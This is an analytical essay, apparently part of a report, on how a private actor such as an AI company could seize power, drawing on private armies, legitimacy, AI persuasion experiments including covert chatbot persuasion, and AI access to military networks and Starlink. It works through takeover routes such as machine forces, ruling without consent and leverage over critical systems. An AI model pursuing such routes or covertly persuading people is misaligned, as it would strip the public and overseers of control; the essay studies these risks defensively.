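Money can also influence legislators before anyone spends it. White thinks much of Fairshake's influence in Congress comes from legislators' fear of becoming its next target, and that its defeats have made them less afraid. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups had about $260 million, which would leave them roughly $90 million after the election. The threat of a hostile advertising campaign may change a legislator's vote on crypto rules, but it would give the industry no hold over the army because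 generals don't face elections.

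## When private wealth has tried to command armed force

Someone who cannot influence generals through elections can try to hire soldiers instead. The English East India Company hired its own army and came to rule much of India. In 2004 a group of investors and mercenaries planned to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea, but most of their men never reached the country. Russia's Wagner group had tens of thousands of fighters when it mutinied in June 2023, but it gave up in about a day. All three had money and trained soldiers, so their other assets must explain why only the Company succeeded.

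### How the East India Company got an army

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade with Asia. They could make laws for their own people and punish offenders, but they lacked their Dutch rivals' explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy, according to the commentary on the *Charter of the East India Company*. Later charters largely made up for this. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) reports that the Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, and mint money from 1677.

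The East India Company had shareholders and a board of directors, but it also held powers that people now associate with governments. Historians call such a body a company-state. In *The company-state*, Philip Stern argues that the Company was already a kind of colonial state in the century before it ruled large territories.

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, attribute monarchs' willingness to give such powers away to the weakness of early modern states. Governments lacked the money, troops and officials to project force across oceans, and England had no permanent public debt until 1694. A voyage to India took about five months, and the cheapest way to get merchants to take the risk was to promise them a monopoly and let them defend it themselves. The Crown lost little because it could not have used these powers in Asia itself.

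The Company was also better suited to the work than its competitors. Its pooled capital let it survive a failed voyage that would have ruined a smaller group of merchants. Its employees could trade on their own account, which gave them a reason to make the business succeed. Portugal's king, by contrast, paid to defend his Asian empire while officials on three-year terms pocketed much of its income.

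The East India Company's army started as a few guards at its trading posts and began to grow in the 1740s, when Britain and France fought each other in India. In June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, Robert Clive's force of about 3,000 defeated an army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who held his troops back and became Bengal's new ruler. The Company won its most important battle much as plotters win a coup, with help from inside the opposing army. It relied more on its own strength seven years later at Buxar, where about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* attributes that victory to better training and weapons.

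In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, appointed the Company *diwan*, or revenue collector, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. According to Banglapedia, he accepted because he had long received nothing from Bengal. By 1769 Clive was telling Parliament that the Company had 20 million subjects, 50,000 soldiers and an income of £5 million to £6 million a year. Srivastava gives a lower figure of 10 million taxpayers, still twice the population of England.

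Unlike almost every other private army, the Company could pay its soldiers with taxes from land it had already conquered, and use those soldiers to conquer more. By the early 19th century it had 250,000 troops, most of them Indians under British officers.

Even that was a small force for the population. Phillips and Sharman say the Company came to rule a fifth of the world's people, which would have been roughly 200 million. That makes about 1.25 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, compared with the 20 in Quinlivan's rule of thumb. The Company managed with so few because Indian princes, landlords and officials kept order and collected taxes on its behalf, and because its opponents rarely all fought at once.

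### How Parliament and the Crown took it back

Conquest was expensive for the East India Company. In 1767 it agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year to keep control of Bengal's revenue, but within three years it could no longer afford the payments. Wars and corruption had drained its funds, and Dutch smugglers had taken its tea trade in America. A famine in Bengal had also damaged its reputation in Britain. When it asked for £1.5 million, the government demanded a say in how the Company ruled. The directors at first said they would rather go without the money. Under the resulting compromise, the Company kept its monopoly but never regained full independence.

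| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Bailed the Company out and installed a governor-general | Sole control of its top appointments |
| 1784 | Created six commissioners to supervise it and banned wars of conquest | The final say on policy |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to competitors | Its monopoly, except on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | Its commercial income |
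| 1853 | Opened civil service posts to competition | The power to hand out jobs |
| 1858 | Transferred India's government to the Crown | Its territory, taxes and army |

The early restrictions did little to stop the fighting. A letter and its reply took ten months, so an official in India could start a war and agree peace terms before an objection from London could arrive. The Company went on to defeat Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs, and by the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent. Its directors were only partly responsible for this, since by then they needed the Crown's approval to appoint a governor-general.

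In 1857 many of the Indian soldiers in the East India Company's largest army turned on their British commanders, and some Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. The Company needed British Army reinforcements, as well as Indian troops who stayed loyal, to put down the uprising. The next year Parliament ended Company rule with *An Act for the better Government of India*, which kept most of the existing organisation. The Company's London staff went to work for a new Secretary of State, and its directors chose seven of the 15 members of the council that advised him. The Crown could take over a working army and tax system because neither depended on the Company's shareholders.

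Phillips and Sharman think the takeover happened because company-states lost their purpose once European governments could send their own soldiers and officials overseas, and because governing large populations cost more than trade could support. A review of their book *Outsourcing Empire* in Connections highlights the next step in their argument, that the cost of war made the Company depend on Parliament for money and so brought in the overseers.

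Srivastava adds a political motive. Using the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, she finds that the Company's leaders came to see their authority as their own right rather than as delegated by the state. The change followed the conquest of Bengal and alarmed politicians who had been content to leave the question vague. In 1773 the House of Commons backed a motion that any territory British subjects acquired belonged to the Crown. Her account of why Parliament wanted control is compatible with the earlier explanation of why it could get it. It is hard to tell from the records which mattered more in 1773, when the Company was both claiming new rights and running out of money.

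The Company is an encouraging example for a private group that wants to dominate a weak state abroad with its own government's approval. It is much less informative about seizing power at home. The Company never controlled Britain, and Parliament complained in the early 1800s that such a wealthy body would threaten the state if its wealth were not so far away. An AI company trying to take over its own country would not have that distance from the government.

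### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

Equatorial Guinea is a small, oil-rich country in central Africa. The plotters wanted to replace its president, Teodoro Obiang, with Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in Spain. Their leader was Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had worked for private military companies in Africa. Prosecutors said Moto had offered $1.8 million and oil rights in return for being installed as president.

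Mann recruited mainly veterans of 32 Battalion, a former South African army unit. On 7 March 2004, police in Zimbabwe seized his Boeing 727 at Harare airport with 64 former soldiers on board. Mann was waiting nearby for weapons, on which he had paid Zimbabwe's state arms company a $180,000 deposit. Two days later, the authorities in Equatorial Guinea arrested 15 more men suspected of being the advance party.

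Investigators and journalists linked about $2 million in total to particular backers, though several of these people denied any part in the plot. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, sent about $285,000. He said it was for an air ambulance business, but in 2005 he pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance the plot and received a fine and a suspended sentence.

Anthropic's share sale raised about 40,000 times as much as the plotters are thought to have had. But more money would not have solved their main problem, which was that other people knew about the plot. In November 2003, two veterans of 32 Battalion told Johann Smith, a security analyst who sometimes advised Obiang, that they had been approached about a coup. Smith sent reports to contacts in the Pentagon and British intelligence in December and January, and the second gave mid-March as the likely date.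 Britain's foreign secretary learned of the plot on 30 January. South African intelligence had reportedly been following it too, and alerted Zimbabwe.

Even if the plane had arrived, the plotters would have had about 80 men to hold a country of more than half a million people. They needed the army to accept Moto once Obiang was gone, and there is little sign that they had arranged this. Courts in Equatorial Guinea later sentenced Mann and the leader of the advance party to 34 years in prison each. Obiang pardoned both men in 2009 and was still president 20 years after the plot.

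### Wagner's mutiny, June 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin had far more force than Mann. He made his fortune in catering, much of it from Russian government contracts. From 2014 he built up Wagner, a private army that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. American officials estimated in early 2023 that it had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, including 40,000 convicts. Wagner also had tanks, artillery and air defences.

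Wagner was a private army funded by the Russian state. President Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, for its wages and bonuses over the previous year. Its shells came from the defence ministry, which Prigozhin publicly accused of withholding them during the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut.

In June 2023 the ministry ordered units like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Prigozhin's independent command, so he had about three weeks to use his army before he lost control of it. On 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps and announced a march against its leaders. By the next morning his men held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of over a million, having met almost no resistance. Another column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft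 and killing at least ten airmen.

Putin went on television that morning and called the mutiny treason. General Sergei Surovikin, who many thought was Prigozhin's best friend in the high command, had already appealed to the fighters to stop. No regular unit openly joined them. Prigozhin's column was, by his own account, 200 kilometres from Moscow that evening when he accepted a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus. He would move to Belarus, and Russia would drop the charges against him.

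Most of the regular army did not fight for Putin that day either, which is roughly what Singh's theory of coups predicts while officers are waiting to see who will win. A respected general who changed sides early might have drawn in others. It is also unclear whether Prigozhin was attempting a coup, because he said he wanted only to remove the defence leadership. Either way, his men had no obvious way to replace the fuel, shells and pay that the state had provided.

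By mid-July the ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of equipment from Wagner. On 23 August Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash. American officials suspected a deliberate explosion, while the Kremlin denied any involvement. Many Wagner fighters signed up with the state. The Africa Corps, a defence ministry force, took over much of Wagner's work in Africa and reportedly helped save Niger's junta in August 2026.

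| Asset | East India Company, 1769 | Equatorial Guinea plotters | Wagner, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 50,000 | About 80 | 25,000, according to Prigozhin |
| Money | Its own taxes and trade | About $2 million from backers | About $1 billion a year from the state |
| Legal authority | Royal charters and the emperor's grant | None | None |
| Allies inside the target | Mir Jafar and other Indian elites | None known | None who openly joined |
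| Who could cut it off | Parliament, slowly | Arms seller and transit country | Defence ministry |

### What defeats private armies

A plot gets harder to keep secret with every recruit. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. A plot of ten people would stay secret about 82% of the time, but a plot of 80 only about 20% of the time. The true odds are unknown, and a leak matters only if somebody acts on it. A force of machines would have this problem only to the extent that it needed human buyers, programmers and mechanics.

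Human soldiers can also desert or turn on whoever pays them. Many of the East India Company's soldiers rebelled against it in 1857, and many Wagner fighters went to work for the Russian defense ministry after their leader had marched against it. Robots would stay under their owner's control unless someone else obtained their software keys.

A private force made up entirely of machines would still have other weaknesses. Building a large force takes time, and outsiders can see much of it happening. Wagner took nine years to reach its full size and could grow openly only because the Russian state wanted it to. Building a force of machines would leave different traces from recruiting soldiers, such as factory orders and power connections.

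Suppliers and financiers can cut off a robot army as easily as a human one. Zimbabwe stopped Simon Mann when he came to collect his weapons. Wagner could win battles but could not make its own shells. The East India Company largely escaped this problem once it had Bengal's taxes, but got into trouble again when it needed a loan.

Governments also respond to armed rivals, whether people or machines do the fighting. Russia's defence ministry moved to absorb Wagner before the mutiny, and Parliament tightened its hold on the East India Company long before the Company's soldiers rebelled. But the response can be slow. Britain took 85 years to go from the first bailout of the Company to full control, and a government that moved that slowly against a rapidly growing machine force would probably lose.

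Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove two of the five obstacles, at least among the fighters. The other three come from outsiders, so a private group could overcome them only if it no longer needed suppliers and could act before the state did. Whether AI could make that possible depends more on factories than on soldiers.

### Successes that no longer look private

These cases may be a biased sample, because when a private army succeeds, its leader becomes a ruler and historians treat the case as part of the history of states. Milan hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza in 1447 to defend it against Venice. He changed sides, blockaded the city and became its duke in 1450. James Brooke, an Englishman, used an inheritance of £30,000 to buy an armed schooner and sailed to Borneo. He helped the local authorities put down a revolt, became ruler of Sarawak in 1841, and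 founded a dynasty that lasted until 1946.

Whether a company succeeded also depends on how one defines success. Phillips and Sharman count the British South Africa Company among the "loss-making failures" of the late 19th century, which is fair from an investor's point of view, since it paid no dividends while it governed. But it did very well by the standard of military control. It used machine guns, which its opponents lacked, to conquer what is now Zimbabwe in the 1890s, and it ruled there until 1923.

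The sample is biased in the other direction too. Plots that collapse before anyone hears of them go unrecorded, and most people have heard of the East India Company but not of its failed imitators. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal set up similar companies but refused to give investors real control, and most of the companies were short-lived. The French ones were so unattractive to investors that nobles could pay off fines by buying shares in them.

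These cases cannot provide a success rate, because estimating one would require listing private forces when they were founded and following each one, including those that disbanded quietly. They are better evidence about the conditions for success, because the winners shared several advantages that the losers lacked. Sforza, Brooke and the two British companies all faced weak or divided opponents. They all had some legal claim or local ally; Sforza had married the previous duke's daughter. No stronger state was determined to stop them at the time.

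The Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, are the clearest example of why that last condition matters. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the government there with about 50 men. He dominated the country through its presidential guard for 11 years, with South African money and French tolerance. France forced him out in 1989. When he returned in 1995 with about 30 men and captured the president, French troops landed within a week and he surrendered.

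## Legitimacy: why people obey

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, held by both the people it governs and those who enforce its orders. The East India Company had already won the Battle of Buxar when it bought legitimacy in Bengal by agreeing to pay the Mughal emperor for the title of revenue collector. Landlords and officials who might have resisted a foreign company's demand for money were used to dealing with whoever held the emperor's grant.

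### Why force alone is expensive

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the 18th-century philosopher David Hume argued that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the many they govern always have more force. A tyrant may force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he has to convince his guards. Fear alone is not enough, because one man can do little by himself, and people fear him only if they expect others to carry out his threats. Hume thought government rested on beliefs about the public interest, the right to rule and the right to property. In another essay, he noted that even the Ottoman sultan, who could take any subject's life, could not impose new taxes.

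Taxes show how much a government saves when people comply without being forced. The American tax authority, the IRS, audits fewer than one in 100 individual returns a year. Suppose someone owes $1,000 on cash income, has a 1% chance of an audit, and would then have to pay the tax plus a 75% fraud penalty. The expected cost of cheating is:

0.01 × $1,750 = $17.50

Fear of a fine alone would make paying taxes worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were above 57%. Yet the IRS estimates that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time.

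The political scientist Margaret Levi describes paying taxes as quasi-voluntary compliance in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). People choose to pay, but the state punishes some of those who don't. Levi argues that they pay when they expect the ruler to keep its side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay too. Compliance can therefore fall quickly, since each person who stops paying gives the others a reason to stop.

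Good records can partly substitute for legitimacy. The IRS finds that people misreport about 1% of wage income, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that nobody else reports. A government that used AI to track every payment could probably collect more tax from people who thought it had no right to the money.

A government also needs fewer security personnel when people accept it. By Quinlivan's rough rule, a country the size of the United States would need over 5 million fewer if its people were peaceful than if they were hostile.

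### Weber's grounds of authority

Max Weber described three reasons people accept authority: tradition, a leader's charisma, and legality, meaning that the leader holds an office under accepted rules. Most modern officials and soldiers obey for the third reason. A captain will follow a general she dislikes, because the general outranks her.

Coup plotters depend on this habit of obedience, so they often announce that they are saving the constitution. Legal rank doesn't always secure obedience. In 2024, South Korean soldiers held back from carrying out an order from their president that many thought unlawful.

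A leader attempting an executive takeover already has a legal title and usually tries to keep it. In El Salvador in 2021, judges appointed by President Nayib Bukele's allies ruled that he could run again despite a constitutional ban. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024, and the next year the legislature abolished term limits. Bukele was popular because crime had fallen sharply, so he could remove checks on his power without fighting his own officials.

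A private force cannot claim the authority of public office, and foreign governments may refuse to deal with it. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves. No country formally recognised the Taliban government until Russia did in July 2025. Lack of recognition left the Taliban with less money and made governing harder, but they stayed in power.

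### What happens when people withdraw consent

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested how much power ordinary people have when they stop cooperating. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. The Harvard Gazette reports that Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, including who took part and how strong the state was. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?*

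Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of non-violent ones and 26% of violent ones succeeded. Non-violent campaigns tend to be larger and more varied, which makes the people a regime depends on more likely to change sides. In Serbia in 2000, for instance, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators.

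Since 2010 the success rate has dropped below 34% for non-violent campaigns and to 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Better repression might also explain part of the decline, since a government that identifies organisers early will face smaller crowds. China's purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest in this way.

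The best-known finding is that movements hardly ever fail once 3.5% of the population (about 12 million people in the United States) actively takes part. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) calls this a tendency, not a law. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, and Bahrain's failed after more than 6% of the population had joined. The Center for American Progress cites Brunei in 1962 as a second exception. The figure is probably best read as a sign of wider support. The Harvard Kennedy School explains that when that many people are willing to take risks in public, many more at home are likely to agree with them.

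Critics also dispute the data. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the dataset leaves out failed non-violent uprisings and overlooks the role of stones and burning cars in some revolutions. Chenoweth and Christopher Shay have since revised the dataset. Omitting failed uprisings would make non-violence look more effective than it is, but probably not by enough to explain a two-to-one difference.

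Bahrain is the most useful case for thinking about machines that replace police and soldiers. Its ruling family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia. The government had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces during the protests in March 2011. The protesters had few relatives or friends in the units facing them, so their numbers did little to make those units change sides.

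### Elected governments, ruling parties and AI companies

People can regard a government as legitimate without trusting it. In spring 2024, only 22% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. Americans still paid their taxes and obeyed its courts. An unpopular elected government can keep its authority because voters accept how it got into office and expect a chance to replace it.

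A ruling party that never faces a free election has to rely more on results, ideology and nationalism, and it is hard to know how well these work. More than 90% of Chinese citizens say they support the Communist Party when researchers ask directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used a method that let people answer without revealing their individual view, and found support of between 50% and 70%. That is still high, but the party cannot be sure how much of it would survive a crisis.

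AI companies have no comparable claim to govern anyone. Hume thought a group with great property but no constitutional share of power would struggle to take authority, because people would ask what right it had to govern. But a group that already had a small constitutional share, he thought, could gradually expand it, as the House of Commons did. By that reasoning, an AI company would gain authority more easily by acquiring official functions from a government than by announcing a government of its own.

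David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes a similar distinction in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, written after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic in a dispute over using its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. Wroe argues that a democratic state answers to all its people and so has a legitimacy that companies, as we now understand them, cannot have. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called for a debate on whether elected governments or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI.

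AI companies have little public trust to build on. In a Pew report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to AI data centres helped Democrats in key races in November 2026. Even a well-liked company would be far from being accepted as a government, since people can trust a firm with their medical questions without believing it has the right to imprison them.

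AI executives attended the G7 summit in June 2026. Their presence was a form of recognition, because governments wanted to hear from them, but it gave them no authority to bind the citizens of any G7 country.

### Can AI manufacture consent?

An actor without legitimacy might try to gain it by using AI to persuade people. Researchers have run several large experiments on AI persuasion since 2024, but none tested whether AI could persuade people to accept a new ruler.

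| What the AI tried to change | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on 707 British political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 percentage points on average |
| Opinions on British policies, against expert human persuaders | 6,923, including a donation test | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| Whether people signed a real petition | 14,779 | 12.8 points in one study, 19.7 in another |
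| Support for a basic income, over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use | 3,160 | About 1 point covertly, 21 in one open conversation |

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes and rated it again. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

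More persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one to make up facts did not help. They also trained a small open model to persuade about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a ruler's opponents could also have persuasive models unless the ruler kept them off the network.

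Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they picked the issues and had weeks to prepare. The debaters tied with the AI only after they received further coaching and the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. When the researchers contacted participants again months later, most of the AI's effect had gone and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A ruler who relied on such conversations would therefore have to keep repeating them.

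Getting people to act may be easier than changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's effect on petition signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. AI could therefore help a leader turn out existing supporters for a rally or a referendum. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, unlike informing on a neighbour or firing on a crowd.

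Opinions about leaders also seem to be harder to shift than opinions about policies. Scientific American reports that when AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,000 Americans, it moved their preferences by only a couple of points. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

The main problem with using AI to persuade people is getting them to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid people to use it at least ten times a week. For some participants, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted a hypothetical vote on the policy by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from no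 effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted the vote by 21 points.

The chatbot had an opportunity to make its argument in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the argument. Those who saw it changed their views less than a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues kept it restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company could probably do somewhat better, but a chatbot that pushed harder would also be easier to detect.

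A government has an advantage over a company here because it can make people listen. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) found that students who used the new politics textbooks China introduced in schools between 2004 and 2010 came to view the country's political system more favourably. An AI tutor in every classroom might influence students more than a textbook does. It would help a ruler who already controlled the schools, though the effect would take years to appear.

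Private persuasion also leaves people unsure what everyone else thinks. In Levi's account, a taxpayer cares whether others are paying, and a chatbot that convinces her in private gives her no evidence about them. Elections and public ceremonies provide that evidence because everyone can see them. A ruler could use AI to fake signs of public support, but people who knew this was possible might stop believing the real ones.

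### Ruling without consent

A ruler whose machines do the work and the fighting might not need to persuade anyone. Hume's argument depends on the governed having more force than the governors, which was true when force came from people. Weber allowed that a ruler whose staff shared his interests against the population could drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects, though the ruler would still need some basis for his relationship with the staff. If AI replaced most of the staff, he would have very few people's opinions to worry about.

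Rose Hadshar of Forethought said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people have leverage even against a government they cannot vote out, because they can always withhold their labour. They would lose that leverage if AI did all economically valuable work. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems from large technology companies help the parties choose candidates, who then compete over handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

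The ruler in this scenario still buys consent, but from people who have little bargaining power. Oil states are a partial comparison, since their rulers don't need to tax most citizens. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king had oil money and a loyal national guard, yet he still promised his subjects about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. Paying them was presumably cheaper or safer than relying on the guard. But he depended on human guards and oil workers, so the case is weak evidence about a ruler who doesn't.

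| What legitimacy does now | If machines did the work and the fighting |
|---|---|
| Makes soldiers and police obey | Hardly needed |
| Gets people to pay taxes | Hardly needed if the ruler owned the machines that produce the wealth |
| Keeps down the cost of policing | Still useful, but surveillance and robots could replace much of it |
| Keeps the people with access to the machines loyal | Still needed |
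| Settles who rules next | Still needed |
| Wins recognition and trade abroad | Still needed while other states have things the ruler wants |

The engineers and officials who could change the machines' instructions would take the place of Hume's palace guards. Even if there were only a dozen, each would have to believe that the ruler would stay in power and keep his promises to them. He could bribe or watch a dozen people far more easily than an army, but any one of them might be able to do more damage than a regiment.

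Succession is harder to automate. Machines that obey one named person need new instructions when he dies, and rivals may disagree about who can issue them. If he names an heir in advance, the heir has a reason to kill or depose him, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. Monarchies and constitutions manage succession through rules that people accept before the ruler dies. A ruler could program such a rule into the machines, but the people able to change the program would have to accept it.

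The argument that a ruler could do without consent is much stronger for keeping power than for gaining it. Until machines can run farms, power stations and factories by themselves, a ruler still depends on millions of people who can strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to build more machines. An actor that made its intentions obvious before then would give these people a reason to resist while doing so could still make a difference.

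## Access to critical systems

A ruler who needs people to run the economy and the army also needs the systems those people use. Critical systems are the networks and infrastructure that a society or army cannot run without, such as payments, power, communications and command systems. An actor that can direct or switch off one of these systems could use a few technicians to do some things that would otherwise take thousands of soldiers.

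### Granted, structural and unauthorised access

Granted access means that a system's owner lets an actor in, usually through a contract or login credentials. Structural access means that others depend on a service the actor provides, so the actor can affect them by changing or withdrawing it. Unauthorised access, or intrusion, means that the actor enters a system without its owner's permission.

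| Kind of access | Reach | How easily others can revoke it | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | What the contract and credentials allow | Easily on paper, but the owner may need months to find a replacement | The owner knows; the public may see only part of the contract |
| Structural | Everything that depends on the service | Only by finding or building a substitute, which can take years | Anyone can see who provides the service, but users may not realise how much they need it |
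| Unauthorised | Whatever the intruder can get into | Often within hours or days, once somebody notices | Hidden until somebody notices |

Access that an institution grants can become structural once the institution depends on it. If an army hires a company to run its supply software and dismisses the staff who used to do the work, it can still cancel the contract, but it may then be unable to feed its troops.

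### AI on American military networks

The American military is the best-documented case of granted access. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three can handle sensitive unclassified information. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

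In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. Anthropic is not included because of a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover two security levels, and that even the lower one holds information classified up to secret.

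The companies have kept different amounts of control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the company's contract. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to deliberately surveil Americans, or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff help oversee their use. The company could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies.

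Google appears to have kept less control over its AI. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the contract as denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

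OpenAI therefore has a formal veto, while Google has almost none. To use its veto, OpenAI would have to notice an unlawful operation on a secret network and be willing to lose the customer and perhaps face retaliation.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren,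 2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards.

Most known military uses of AI are far removed from command. On GenAI.mil, ChatGPT helps with planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. One official said in September that the platform could not connect to an email inbox, and that a task taking 20 minutes with a commercial model at home took four hours on government systems. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, is closer to combat and now uses models from OpenAI and xAI. In October the Pentagon also began a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A system that helped decide which officials could see documents might have more influence than one that drafted them.

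### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where there is no other secure network. As the provider, SpaceX has access to a system the army relies on in the war.

According to a July 2025 Reuters investigation, summarised in ARISE News' *Reuters*, Elon Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Kherson and in some other areas in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced there. Reuters reported that after staff disabled at least 100 terminals, drones lost their connections, artillery units could not coordinate, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic during the outage and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in the Daily Asian Age (2025). SpaceX called the report inaccurate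 without saying which part was wrong.

The second intervention helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals and begun fitting them to attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government agreed on a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX switched off the rest. It also made terminals shut down above 90 kilometres an hour so that drones could not carry them. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian units had "lost all control", according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected only inconvenience and inefficiency, because the Russians still had military radios and fibre-optic cables. The adviser had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Russia kept fighting.

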